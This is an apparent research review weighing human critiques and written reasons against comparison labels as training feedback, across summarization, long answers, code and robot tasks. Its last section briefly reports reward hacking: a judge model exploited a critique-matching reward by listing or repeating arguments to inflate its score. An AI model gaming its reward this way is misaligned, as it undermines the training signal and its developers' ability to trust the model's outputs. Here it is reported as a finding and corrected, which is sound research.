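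At test time, InstructGPT wrote 64 summaries of each post and the reward model picked one. Scheurer and colleagues report that this method beat every fine-tuning method, including ILF, at all three dataset sizes. In a second evaluation of the systems trained on 5,000 posts, judges also ranked a combination of this method and ILF, in which the ILF model wrote the 64 summaries and the reward model picked one.

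| System | Annotations used in training | Win rate, percent (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| ILF model, best of 64 | 5,000 critiques and 5,000 comparison labels | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| InstructGPT, best of 64 | 5,000 comparison labels | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
| ILF model, one summary | 5,000 critiques | 36.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries | 5,000 summaries | 35.4 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to write a critique and then a refinement | 5,000 critiques | 26.1 ± 1.7 |

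ILF scored 36.0 percent in this evaluation and 31.3 percent in the first, on the same summaries. The team attributes the difference to noise in human judgements. Because the difference is larger than ILF's 4-point lead over unrevised summaries, figures from the two evaluations should not be mixed. For instance, the combined method's 50.8 percent should be compared with 36.0 and 45.1, not with 31.3.

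In the second evaluation, comparison labels beat critiques by 9.1 points with the same number of items. The gap would be wider if the two were matched on annotation time instead. Best-of-64 also beat ILF in the first evaluation, so both evaluations go against the argument that motivated the studies.

Neither is a clean measurement of the annotations, because best-of-64 had 64 attempts at each post, while ILF had one, and the two methods started from different models. A fairer test would have used the same training step for both kinds of annotation. For example, the team could have fine-tuned GPT-3 on the summaries that the reward model chose for the training posts, then compared single summaries from that model and ILF, but it did not run this test.

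Results from the combined system partly separate the effect of critiques from that of the reward model. Using the reward model to select from 64 ILF summaries, instead of sampling once, raised the ILF model's win rate by 14.8 points. Replacing InstructGPT with the ILF model under the same best-of-64 procedure added 5.7 points, so critiques seem to have added something that the reward model had not supplied. But the 5.7 points also reflect the switch to a fine-tuned GPT-3, which may help without critiques. In the first evaluation, GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries was already 4.8 points ahead of InstructGPT. The experiments did not include best-of-64 sampling from that model.

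Scheurer and colleagues conclude from the combined result that the two methods learn different things about human preferences and that their gains add together. This is plausible, but the combined system also used twice as many annotations as either method alone. It is hard to say whether mixing the two types is better than collecting more of one without a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, or on the still larger number that annotators could have made in the same time.

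The reward model was also useful for ILF's selection step, which picks the best of five refinements. The team compared selection methods by counting how often judges preferred the chosen refinement to a random one. Judges preferred the reward model's pick 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for the rule ILF used, although simply taking the longest refinement did as well as the reward model, at 65.0 percent. ILF might have performed better with the reward model, but it would then have depended on comparison labels too.

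The last row of the table shows a variant that trains on the text of the critiques, which ILF discards. The model learned to read a summary, critique it and then write an improved version. It did 9.9 points worse than ILF. The team suspects that producing both texts was too hard for the model, that 5,000 examples were too few, or that its settings were inadequate.

### Reward-model accuracy at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons

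How well best-of-64 works depends on how accurately the reward model predicts what people prefer. The team measured this accuracy on 500 validation posts as the share of pairs in which the model agreed with the annotator's choice. Random guessing would score 50 percent. If annotators are right about 82 percent of the time, as their rate of agreement implies, even a perfect reward model would match only about 82 percent of the labels.

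Accuracy can be translated into an expected benefit with a simple model. Suppose that quality and the reward model's scores both follow a bell curve across the possible summaries of a post, with correlation ρ. The reward model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and the highest-scoring of 64 summaries is better than an average one by about 2.34ρ standard deviations of quality, because the largest of 64 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.

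| Comparison labels | Accuracy, percent | Implied correlation | Expected gain from best-of-64, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.4 ± 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 73.4 ± 1.9 | 0.67 | 1.6 |

The last two columns are illustrative, and label noise probably makes their values too low. They still show why a mediocre reward model can be valuable, since choosing from 64 candidates amplifies a weak signal. They also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first 1,000 labels. Accuracy on a smaller set of 200 development pairs levels off even earlier, with values of 54.5, 68.5 and 69.5 percent.

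With 100 labels, the reward model's accuracy was barely distinguishable from chance, and the reported figure may be slightly too high because the team used the validation pairs to decide which version of the model to keep. Yet Scheurer and colleagues report that best-of-64 beat the fine-tuning methods at this size too, though they plot the results by dataset size and do not state the win rate for 100 labels in the text. A reward model that picked at random would have been enough to win, because InstructGPT's summaries had a win rate of 22.5 percent without any selection, while ILF with 100 critiques had reached only 19.6 percent. The experiment with 100 annotations therefore mainly compared InstructGPT with a lightly fine-tuned GPT-3, and it gives almost no information about whether a critique or a comparison label is worth more.

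Critiques should have their best chance of outperforming preference labels on small datasets, so a comparison at 100 annotations might have favoured them if both methods had started from the same model.

Comparison labels are also worth more when their annotators and summaries match those in the test data. The team trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on 90,000 comparisons from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, which also used Reddit posts but had different annotators and summaries. This model predicted the new annotators' choices 68.6 percent of the time, about as well as the model trained on 1,000 new labels and worse than the one trained on 5,000. On the older test data, the model with 5,000 new labels scored 61.9 percent, and the one with 90,000 old labels scored 69.3 percent. Scheurer and colleagues infer that a reward model can be very sample-inefficient when its training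 and test data differ, so any estimate of how many comparison labels a critique is worth would depend heavily on which labels are used.

Neither method's count includes the annotations the team used for tuning. The team used the 200 development pairs to choose the reward models' settings and the 500 validation pairs to decide when to stop training them. For the ILF runs, it reused settings it had tuned on annotators' summaries. A developer with only 100 annotations could not have tuned either method this way.

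### The price of 64 attempts

For every request, best-of-64 has InstructGPT generate 64 summaries of up to 48 tokens each, or up to 3,072 tokens in total, and the reward model has to process the post together with each candidate. The ILF model generates one summary. Annotation is done once, while this extra computation grows with use, so comparison labels might suit a system that serves few requests, and critiques might suit one that serves millions, even if the labels produced better summaries.

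In a blog post about their work, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, the researchers attribute best-of-64's win over a single round of ILF to its use of computation at test time. They hoped that further rounds of ILF, with critiques of the improved model's outputs, would narrow the gap.

The 2023 study had already tested this on a small scale, with 100 critiques per round. After two rounds, the model won 53.2 percent of comparisons with one that had instead received a second batch of 100 first-round refinements. It had no clear advantage over a stronger alternative, GPT-3 fine-tuned in one go on the same total number of first-round refinements. Against that model, it won 49.4 percent of comparisons after two rounds and 50.9 percent after three, each with a standard error of 1.9 points.

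The ILF model had trained in stages, however, while its rival had trained on everything at once. To control for this, the team also pooled the refinements from all rounds and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-3 on them. This model won 55.6 percent of the time with 300 refinements from three rounds, but only 48.9 percent with 200 from two rounds. The team hypothesised that a model trained in stages forgets earlier rounds as it trains on later ones, but could not explain why pooling did not help with 200 refinements. Critiques of an improved model's outputs may therefore be more useful than critiques of the original's, but only one of the two results supports this. These comparisons are all between versions of ILF, so they do not show whether extra rounds would let it catch up with best-of-64.

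### What has happened to the contest since

In *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, the researchers wrote, "we do not demonstrate higher sample efficiency in our papers", although they thought ILF might become more efficient with larger models and more data. They also did not consider it a drop-in replacement for reinforcement learning with a reward model, partly because comparisons are much easier to collect than good critiques. Neither study confirmed the 2022 paper's argument about information per evaluation, which had been a reason to try the method.

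No one appears to have compared ILF with best-of-64 again using new annotators or newer models. The 2024 journal version reprints the 2023 summarization results, so it is not a second experiment. It also describes ILF as reaching roughly human-level summaries with "only 5000 examples", but it was the combined system that reached that level, and that system also used 5,000 comparison labels.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) is the closest later test. It introduces a method called ALT and compares it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. ALT matched PPO's performance on summarization with 20 percent of the samples. This result bears more directly on sample efficiency than those of the two earlier studies, and it favours textual feedback. It does not overturn the 2023 result, because it tests a different training method against a different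 baseline. The 20 percent is also a proportion of samples, so it does not measure how many minutes of human work either method would need.

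## Experiments with human critiques on other tasks

Studies on other tasks have compared critiques with preference labels on more equal terms than the 2023 summarization study did. Since 2024, researchers have tested human text feedback against human comparisons on long written answers and robot movements, and text did better each time. But the margins are uncertain, and the "text" ranges from a ticked box to a spoken paragraph. Several other results that seem to show critiques are efficient either did not test comparison labels or did not use human critiques.

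### Marked passages in long answers

CH-Wang and colleagues chose a task in which answers are hard to compare. They collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each document, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, write two long answers to each question. Annotators often disagreed about which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

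Annotators gave most of their feedback by ticking reasons from a list. The list came from a pilot in which three annotators explained each highlight in their own words. The team sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy" and "It credits the wrong source for a claim." The four new annotators who worked from this list marked 4.7 disliked passages per response and 0.5 liked ones. The rewriting model received the ticked reasons as short sentences, each attached to a passage. In terms of the five-step problem, this feedback gives an error's location and type, but usually not the correction.

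Llama then rewrote its own answers. In one example, it had analysed a customer's review of the restaurant Nacho Daddy and briefly mentioned the complaint about too few toppings. In the rewritten answer, it explained why well-covered chips matter to the customer's enjoyment.

The team trained Llama on several kinds of preference pairs built from the same 277 annotated responses. One version used ordinary comparison labels, and the others treated a rewrite as preferred to the text it replaced. Four people judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new questions, and an AI judge compared answers to 138 questions. The results are Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64 percent.

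| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the gap to the top model | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites as examples, no pairs | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Comparison labels | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
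| Single edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Single edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

In human comparisons, the model trained on all the single edits leads the comparison-label model by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73 percent of the time. The interval is wide, from 4 points (nearly an even match) to 247 points (an 81 percent win rate), because each model took part in only about 75 comparisons. The AI judge also favors the single-edit model, by 253 points with an interval of 207 to 291, and its larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation for the lead.

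The comparison-label model, however, was trained differently from the others. Every model trained on rewrites was first fine-tuned on the full rewrites as examples of good output. The comparison-label model skipped this step because annotators who only pick a winner produce no rewrites to imitate. Fine-tuning alone did not improve quality (second row of the table), but it could have helped the later training by making the preferred texts familiar to the model. The team could have run a cleaner test by also training on comparison labels starting from the fine-tuned model, or by training on rewrites without the fine-tuning step.

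The arms also used different training objectives. The team tried four for each kind of pair and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. Direct preference optimization worked best for comparison labels, and a variant designed for pairs of similar texts for the rest. This was a reasonable way to give each method its best chance. Using one objective for everything would have been unfair to the rewrites, since direct preference optimization sometimes made the model degenerate badly when trained on single edits. However, the 169 points reflect the effects of both the annotations and the objectives.

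The comparison-label arm also improved little on the original Llama, gaining only 21 points, or a win rate of 53 percent, according to the AI judge. A few hundred comparisons of randomly sampled answers may be too few to teach an 8-billion-parameter model much, just as 100 labels were too few for the reward model in the summarization study. The arm may have had even fewer comparisons than reported. CH-Wang and colleagues give 277 pairs, but 277 responses read two at a time make only about 139 comparisons, and they do not explain the difference. The experiment is therefore evidence about very small datasets and does not show what would happen with 5,000 annotations.

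A footnote in the paper understates the gain. It reports an improvement from 1612 to 1634 for 9 percent more annotation time, but the 9 percent is the extra time over plain comparison, so the matching improvement is from 1465 to 1634. The 1612 is the score for full rewrites, which need the same marked passages as single edits. The difference between 1612 and 1634 is well within the noise.

Training on all 1,303 single edits instead of a sample of 277 raised the score by only 14 points with human judges and 27 with the AI judge, so the number of pairs mattered little. Most of the benefit came from comparing an answer with an improved version of it instead of comparing two random answers. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test whether Llama could have made equally good rewrites without human marks, and they list automated feedback as future work.

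### Corrections to a robot

Critiques have also been tested on robots, where an annotator must watch two movements to compare them but only one to give a critique. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people correct a robot arm with short phrases such as "move farther from the stove". Each phrase critiques one movement and gives the direction in which it should change.

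The team first trained a model on pairs of recorded movements, each pair labeled with a sentence describing how the second movement differed from the first. The model represents movements and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space, so adding the numbers for "move farther from the stove" to those for a movement gives an improved version that the robot never has to carry out. A reward model then learns to score the improved version above the original, using the same σ formula as for comparison labels.

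Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed or height instead, so the distance to the stove is probably what most needs fixing. The reward model therefore also learns to prefer the version with the requested correction to versions with other corrections. One phrase gives several comparisons, and in simulation the reward model learned better from both kinds of comparison together than from either alone.

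In two simulated environments, the reward model learned faster from phrases than from the same number of comparisons. But the simulated person had an advantage in giving phrases. The simulation chose what to criticise by measuring how the movement differed from the best possible one, while the simulated comparisons used only the scores of the two movements shown. Real people do not always know what the best movement would look like.

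In a more informative study, a robot had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Ten participants each gave feedback on 20 randomly chosen items with each method. Half the participants started with comparisons and half with phrases. After every five items, the participant rated the movement that the reward model currently scored highest. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher for phrases than for comparisons (p < 0.05).

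Participants also took 11.3 percent less time per item with phrases than with comparisons, even including typing, because they watched one movement instead of two. Phrases were therefore more efficient both per item and per minute, which neither summarization study showed. In Yang and colleagues' survey afterwards, phrases scored 23.9 percent higher on average across the questions about the experience. Nine participants called phrases time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but more found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for phrases).

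The two arms were well matched, since the same people judged the same robot and the reward models were trained with similar objectives. The weakness is that neither the items nor the minutes include the preparation. Before the study, the team had collected 321 movements and 496 sentences to train the model that interprets phrases. The sentences described speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon, the same three features the instructions asked participants to care about. The model had therefore been trained on roughly the topics people would want to talk about, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can interpret feedback only about objects in its training data. A language model that can already interpret most written complaints would need less preparation, but complaints about its outputs would also vary more.

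Oddly, the average rating with phrases dropped between the fifth and tenth items. The team suspects that this was noise from the small sample, or that people are more lenient towards the robot early on.

Other researchers have added text to pairwise comparisons. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show annotators two complete movements and let them name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and say which movement is better on each. A reward model learns to score a movement on whatever quality the text describes, and the team then trains the robot to do well on all the named qualities. Across four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two simulated ones, this outperformed methods that used a single overall preference or only success and failure by 38 percentage points.

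One of the simulated tasks shows why an overall preference can be uninformative. The robot should quickly place a nut on the right-hand peg, but every recorded movement is either fast and to the left peg or slow and to the right peg. An annotator comparing one of each can reward speed or the correct peg, but not both. With separate labels for speed and peg choice, the robot can learn to combine them, although no recording shows both.

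The 38 points do not show that critiques are more efficient than comparison labels, because the richer method also uses comparison labels, several for each pair. An annotator who names three qualities gives up to three bits for one viewing. The method does suggest that much of the ordinary label's weakness comes from merging several judgements into one, which a critique avoids by naming the quality at issue.

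The largest difference in time comes from a study of users who find comparing tiring. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them, including how fast it should move and how close it should come. The participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways, in random order. Speaking or typing freely took 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average, and a questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds. The comparison method needed 153 choices, but participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that pace, they could have made about nine comparisons in the time free feedback took.

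This study does not show which method produces better behaviour, because the comparison data were incomplete and the team did not test the resulting robot settings against each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used a framework from occupational therapy to turn the free-form feedback into rules, so the rules drew on clinical knowledge that the participants had not supplied. Participants and three therapists rated the rules favourably. The questionnaire, which involves no text, was the fastest method, so asking people directly may be enough when there are only three settings.

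### Comparison arms that choose their pairs poorly

That method required 153 choices because it asks about every possible pair. The other comparison arms were less extreme, but none used pairs selected to be informative. CH-Wang and colleagues paired two random answers from Llama, and the 2024 robot study drew its movements at random.

Random pairing wastes labels when labels are scarce. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared Swiss InfoGain with the usual approach of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs. Swiss InfoGain matches options with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and picks the pairs expected to be most informative. It performed better with substantially fewer annotations. The theoretical guarantee for the GINOP algorithm also relies on choosing which options to compare.

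A developer could also choose which outputs to have critiqued, so better selection might help both critiques and comparisons. Yang and colleagues list this as future work for their phrases. Until someone tests both methods with selection, the results above compare critiques with an inefficient version of comparison labelling, and the reported advantages may be too large.

### Words against numbers

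Two further studies test the narrower question of whether written feedback teaches more than numerical feedback from the same source. Neither study uses critiques written by people.

In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one above, train simulated robots and vehicles on a few expert demonstrations and many imperfect ones. A program reads measurements such as the distance to an object and produces a label giving how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how to move instead. A small language model learns to predict these labels from the situation and the action. The researchers then train the controller to copy the expert, with an extra penalty when its action makes the language model less likely to predict the expert's label.

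To find out what the words add, the team built two variants from the same labels. One collapses each label to a single reward number, and the other keeps the three parts but turns them into categories. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks for a simple controller and for a diffusion policy, a more flexible controller that builds each action by removing noise step by step.

| Feedback | Simple controller, percent | Diffusion policy, percent |
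|---|---|---|
| None (expert demonstrations only) | 72 | 79 |
| Single reward number | 73 | 78 |
| Three categories | 74 | 79 |
| Full label in words | 79 | 83 |

Using words instead of the reward number raised success rates by 6 points for the simple controller and 5 for the diffusion policy, but the gains varied across tasks. On closing a box, the simple controller succeeded 80.4 percent of the time with words, 63.6 percent with the number and 82.0 percent with categories, so the three-part structure mattered more than the wording on that task. On pushing two blocks, the success rate was 47.2 percent with words and 40.4 percent with categories. Results also varied considerably between training runs. On moving a ball with a robotic hand, the diffusion policy with reward numbers had a standard deviation of 21.8 points, twice the gap between it and the version with words.

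The numerical reward was a weak baseline, since adding it to the expert demonstrations worked hardly better than giving no feedback. The poor result may be due more to how the team converted labels into numbers than to numerical rewards in general.

The tests that changed the labels' wording are more useful for judging human critiques. On the box task, the simple controller's success rate fell from 80.4 to 68.0 percent when the labels kept their meaning but used varied, wordy, human-like descriptions. This lost about half of the gain over the 54.8 percent achieved without labels. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels, success was 55.2 percent, no better than with labels shuffled at random. Its descriptions of how to move agreed with the rule-based ones only 18.8 percent of the time. Neat, accurate labels from a program are therefore close to a best case, and human annotators, who vary their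 wording and make mistakes, would probably achieve less with this method. A larger captioning model recovered some of the loss.

The other study, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, claims that ALT matches PPO with a fifth of the samples. These samples are the Reddit posts used in training, about 19,000 for ALT and 116,000 for PPO, not annotations or critiques. ALT generated and scored 96 summaries of each post it drew, or about 2 million summaries over its ten rounds of training.

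ALT gave one-word feedback on each summary by translating a reward model's score into "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" or "Horrible". The language model learned to write summaries that matched each word, and at test time it received the word "Excellent". The reward model had learned from the human comparison labels that Stiennon and colleagues collected, so ALT's result cannot show that critiques could replace comparison labels.

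The experiment does show that it matters whether the feedback is in words. The control was a version of an earlier method, Quark, that marks the same five levels with newly invented symbols. With the same 19,000 posts, GPT-4 preferred Quark's summaries to PPO's only 36 percent of the time, against 50 percent for ALT's. The model has already learned the meaning of a word like "Excellent" but must learn that of a new symbol. Both methods needed fewer posts than PPO, however, since Quark also overtook PPO on the reward model's score.

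In one arm, ALT did use real critiques, which GPT-3.5 wrote in free text. After six rounds, its summaries were hardly better than those of the model it started from, winning 51 percent of the time, and they won only 33 percent of the time against PPO's. The researchers saw GPT-3.5 give contradictory critiques of the same summary and suspect that this kept the model from learning. Better critics might change the outcome, but this experiment supports short, consistent feedback and gives no evidence for free text.

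### Older results without a comparison-label arm

Two earlier studies of language models have no comparison-label arm, although people often read them as evidence that critiques need less data.

The code-writing half of *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and 974 beginner-level Python tasks with automatic tests. For about a third of the tasks, all 30 of the model's attempts failed. For each of these tasks, hired annotators picked one failed program, preferably one that looked easy to fix. They explained what was wrong with it and how to repair it, and wrote a repaired version. The team trained one copy of the model to repair programs from these critiques. That copy then repaired programs for other tasks, and the team trained a fresh copy on the repairs that passed the tests.

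On 100 new tasks, the final ILF model's first attempt was correct 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the model trained on the annotators' repaired programs, 26 percent for the untrained model, and 22 percent for the model trained on the task set's own reference solutions. With ten attempts, the ILF model and the model trained on the annotators' repairs each solved 68 percent of the tasks. As with summaries, the model seems to have learned more easily from text close to what it would write itself, and the reference solutions included more programs to which it assigned low probability.

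These are large gains for a small number of critiques, but the total depends on which critiques are counted. The team counts 122, of which 44 were used to teach the repair model and 78 led to the final training examples. To get those 78, annotators critiqued programs for 128 tasks, because the repair model never produced a working program for the other 50. The method therefore used 172 critiques, as well as 44 repaired programs written by hand.

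The tests also contributed to the result by identifying which programs needed a critique and filtering out every failed repair. Summaries and conversations have no such filter. The reported baselines do not include training the model on its own correct programs from the easier two thirds of the tasks, which would require no annotation. They also do not include comparison labels, which would have provided little information on these tasks. Such labels only rank outputs the model already produces, and ranking two failing programs reveals little about how to write one that passes. A critique can introduce a solution the model did not find. Coding tasks the model always fails are probably the best case for critiques, and the experiment does not show how far the result extends to tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

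The other study, *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023), makes more explicit comparisons. The team collected 1,000 records, each with a prompt, an answer, a critique and a revised answer. The critiques listed good and bad aspects of the answer, and the instructions ruled out generic remarks such as "the response is flawed". Annotators then wrote the revised answer themselves, and a second person checked every record. The team fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model with 40 billion parameters, to write the critique and then the revised answer.

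The resulting model could improve other models' answers, including ChatGPT's. On 80 test questions, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to ChatGPT's original 56.6 percent of the time after one round of revision and 65.9 percent after five. Human judges preferred the revised answer 58.2 percent of the time after one round. The standard error is up to about 5.5 points, so the evidence of improvement is weak after one round but clear after five. Most failures came from revisions that were shorter or less structured than the original, so GPT-4's preference for detail may have influenced the scores.

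The team trained models with 6, 20 and 40 billion parameters on 200 to 1,000 records and compared each model's revisions with its original answers. Quality rose steeply up to about 600 records and levelled off from 800. With 800 records, revisions beat the original answers 81.6 percent of the time for the 40-billion-parameter model, 74.7 percent for the 20-billion model, and 65.0 percent for the 6-billion model. Larger models benefited more from the same critiques, as Scheurer and colleagues had also found for refinements.

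Jin and colleagues infer from these results that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from comparisons. The study has no comparison-label arm, so it doesn't measure how many comparisons would produce the same results. Each record also contains a full answer written by a person, so it is a demonstration as well as a critique and takes much more work to produce than a label. In a test of the critique's own contribution, human judges preferred the version with critiques to one without them 54.0 percent of the time.

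A comparison-label arm of the same size would have had some chance of working. In the summarization study, a reward model trained on only 1,000 comparisons predicted annotators' choices 67 percent of the time, and Falcon could have generated several answers to each question for such a model to select from.

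## Adding written reasons to preference labels

Another way to measure what text contributes is to pair each comparison label with a written reason, then train one model on the labels alone and another on the same labels plus the reasons. The difference in performance reflects both the reasons and any extra training step needed to use them. The labels with reasons also take annotators more effort to produce.

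### Two trajectories that differ in two ways

A reason should help most when two options differ in several ways, because the label doesn't show which difference mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated robots.

Suppose that a robot arm picks up a large red cube in trajectory A and a small blue cube in trajectory B, and the annotator prefers A. A simple reward model could score each trajectory as

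r = a · size + b · red,

where size is 1 for the large cube and 0 for the small one, and red is 1 for the red cube and 0 for the blue one. A scores a + b and B scores 0, so the model predicts the label with probability σ(a + b). Three quite different models then fit the label equally well. The table also shows what each would predict if the colours were swapped.

| Weights | Probability of preferring large red to small blue | Probability of preferring large blue to small red |
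|---|---|---|
| Size only (a = 2, b = 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Colour only (a = 0, b = 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A thousand more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish these models. If both weights start at zero, training would raise them equally and produce the model in the middle row.

Now suppose the annotator adds "the cube is larger". Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, splits each score into a part related to the reason, here a · size, and a remainder, here b · red. It trains the first part to account for the label by itself, which raises a. It also penalises any difference in the remainder between the two trajectories, which pushes b towards zero. The result is close to the top row. In the full method, nobody supplies the features. Instead, a neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, a language model does the same for the reason,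 and the method makes the split by projecting the first list onto the second.

A second comparison label could also have solved the problem. If the annotator compared a large blue cube with a small red one, the choice would show whether size or colour mattered. Written reasons are therefore most useful when the data contain no such pair or nobody has thought to vary the colour.

Hwang and colleagues built their experiment so that no such pair existed. In one version, the robot learned to pick up the larger cube in one task and place the larger cube in a bin in another. During training, the larger cube was always red in the first task and always blue in the second. Each task had 1,000 labelled pairs. With the training colours, every method predicted the preferences at least 94 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours.

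| Training data and method | Picking, percent | Placing, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.0 | 82.0 |
| Labels and reasons, with the reason as an extra training target | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| Labels and reasons, ReCouPLe with a looser penalty | 63.3 | 80.7 |
| Labels and reasons, ReCouPLe | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Labels, with reasons for a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe | 78.3 | 94.0 |

Adding the same reasons improved results on the picking task by 22 points with one method and by 2 or 3 points with the others, so most of the benefit depended on how the method used the text. The reasons also contained little new information, because every pair had the same one, "the cube is larger", and the task description given to all the models already mentioned the larger cube. This may be why a quarter of the reasons worked nearly as well as all of them.

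The researchers also varied the number of pairs, which gives a rare estimate of how many labels a reason can replace. On the picking task, 200 pairs with reasons led to 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for 2,000 pairs without them, a more than tenfold reduction in labels. On the placing task, the reduction was less than threefold, since 500 pairs without reasons (76.0 percent) did slightly better than 200 with them (74.7 percent).

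Reasons made much less difference where the researchers had not planted a misleading feature. They tested this on three other robot tasks with 2,000 pairs each and varied reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly". The models trained with reasons scored from 7 points worse to 8 points better than the model trained without them, and the researchers see no meaningful difference overall. But on a fourth task, for which the models had seen no labels, reasons raised accuracy from 54.7 to 66.3 percent.

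A program generated all the labels and reasons in these experiments, and every reason named something that contributed to the preference. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that human reasons would be less reliable. When they replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on the picking task rose from 82.0 to 86.7 percent. The robot controllers in the previous section, by contrast, did worse when their labels varied in wording.

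### Reasons in direct preference optimization

Preferences between texts are just as ambiguous, so Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a reason to each pair used in direct preference optimization. For a prompt x, a preferred output A and a rejected output B, they minimise

−log σ(β[d(A) − d(B)]) − γ log π(reason | x, A preferred to B),

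where π is the model in training and d(y) is the log-probability that it gives to output y minus the log-probability that the starting model gives to it. The constant β sets how strongly these differences count. The first term is ordinary direct preference optimization. The second trains the same model to explain the choice when someone asks for an explanation, and γ sets its weight.

Just and colleagues report that adding written reasons to preference labels can reduce the data needed to as little as a third of what ordinary direct preference optimization requires. With equal amounts of data, the win rate against the starting model improved by 8 to 9 percent. The model also became less prone to long-winded answers and false statements. When the reasons mentioned conciseness, its answers became much shorter.

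This is the most direct claim that reasons reduce the number of labels needed, but a language model wrote the reasons, and in some cases the model had no more than 8 billion parameters. The annotators provided only their choices, so the model had to guess why they made them. In the cube example, it could guess colour as easily as size. The gain suggests that ordinary training doesn't make full use of each label, but it provides little evidence about the value of asking people to explain their choices.

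Just and colleagues also analyse the question with information theory and find that a reason is most informative when it predicts the preference well and the prompt and outputs alone would lead to a biased prediction. The confounded cubes fit that description. But the analysis concerns a model that reads the reason before predicting the label, while a language model trained in this way has to answer users without a written reason as input.

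### Human critiques as a second reward

Wang and colleagues use reasons written by people, including those in HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons in which annotators explained their choices. They first checked how often a generative reward model, or judge, chooses the right output for the wrong reasons. When judges chose the same output as the annotators, their arguments were flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 percent for a smaller model built for judging. In one example, a judge declared two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The annotator had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

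The team's second reward, for agreeing with the human's critique, comes from a small model, GPT-5 mini, which picks out the core arguments in both texts and counts the matches. It then calculates

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's arguments that the human also made, and R is the share of the human's arguments that the judge made. If the human gives two arguments and the judge gives three, one of them shared, then P is 1/3, R is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. If the judge's three arguments include both of the human's, F1 is 0.8. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, with a bonus of at most 1 when F1 exceeds 0.5. The judge gets no bonus for good arguments that lead to the wrong verdict.

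The human critique makes this check much more reliable. On 49 judge-written critiques that the team had graded by hand, GPT-5 mini agreed with the grade 49 percent of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 86 percent of the time when it compared the critique with the human's. The judge still learned to exploit the reward. When the team rewarded R alone, the judge listed as many arguments as possible. In long training runs it repeated the same argument, so the team instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

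To measure the effect, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without the second reward, keeping the data and settings the same. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 73.8 percent with it and 71.3 percent without it, a gain of 2.6 points before rounding. The gain was smaller on average across seven test sets, at 1.9 points. (The paper prints an average of 64.8 percent for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4.)

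The advantage looked larger when Wang and colleagues used each judge to supply rewards for training the same language model, then had four strong models compare the results. The model trained with the critique-supervised judge won 52.3 percent of the comparisons and lost 39.4 percent, a win rate of 56.5 percent with ties counted as half. Its answers were also shorter, so the four models were not simply preferring longer answers.

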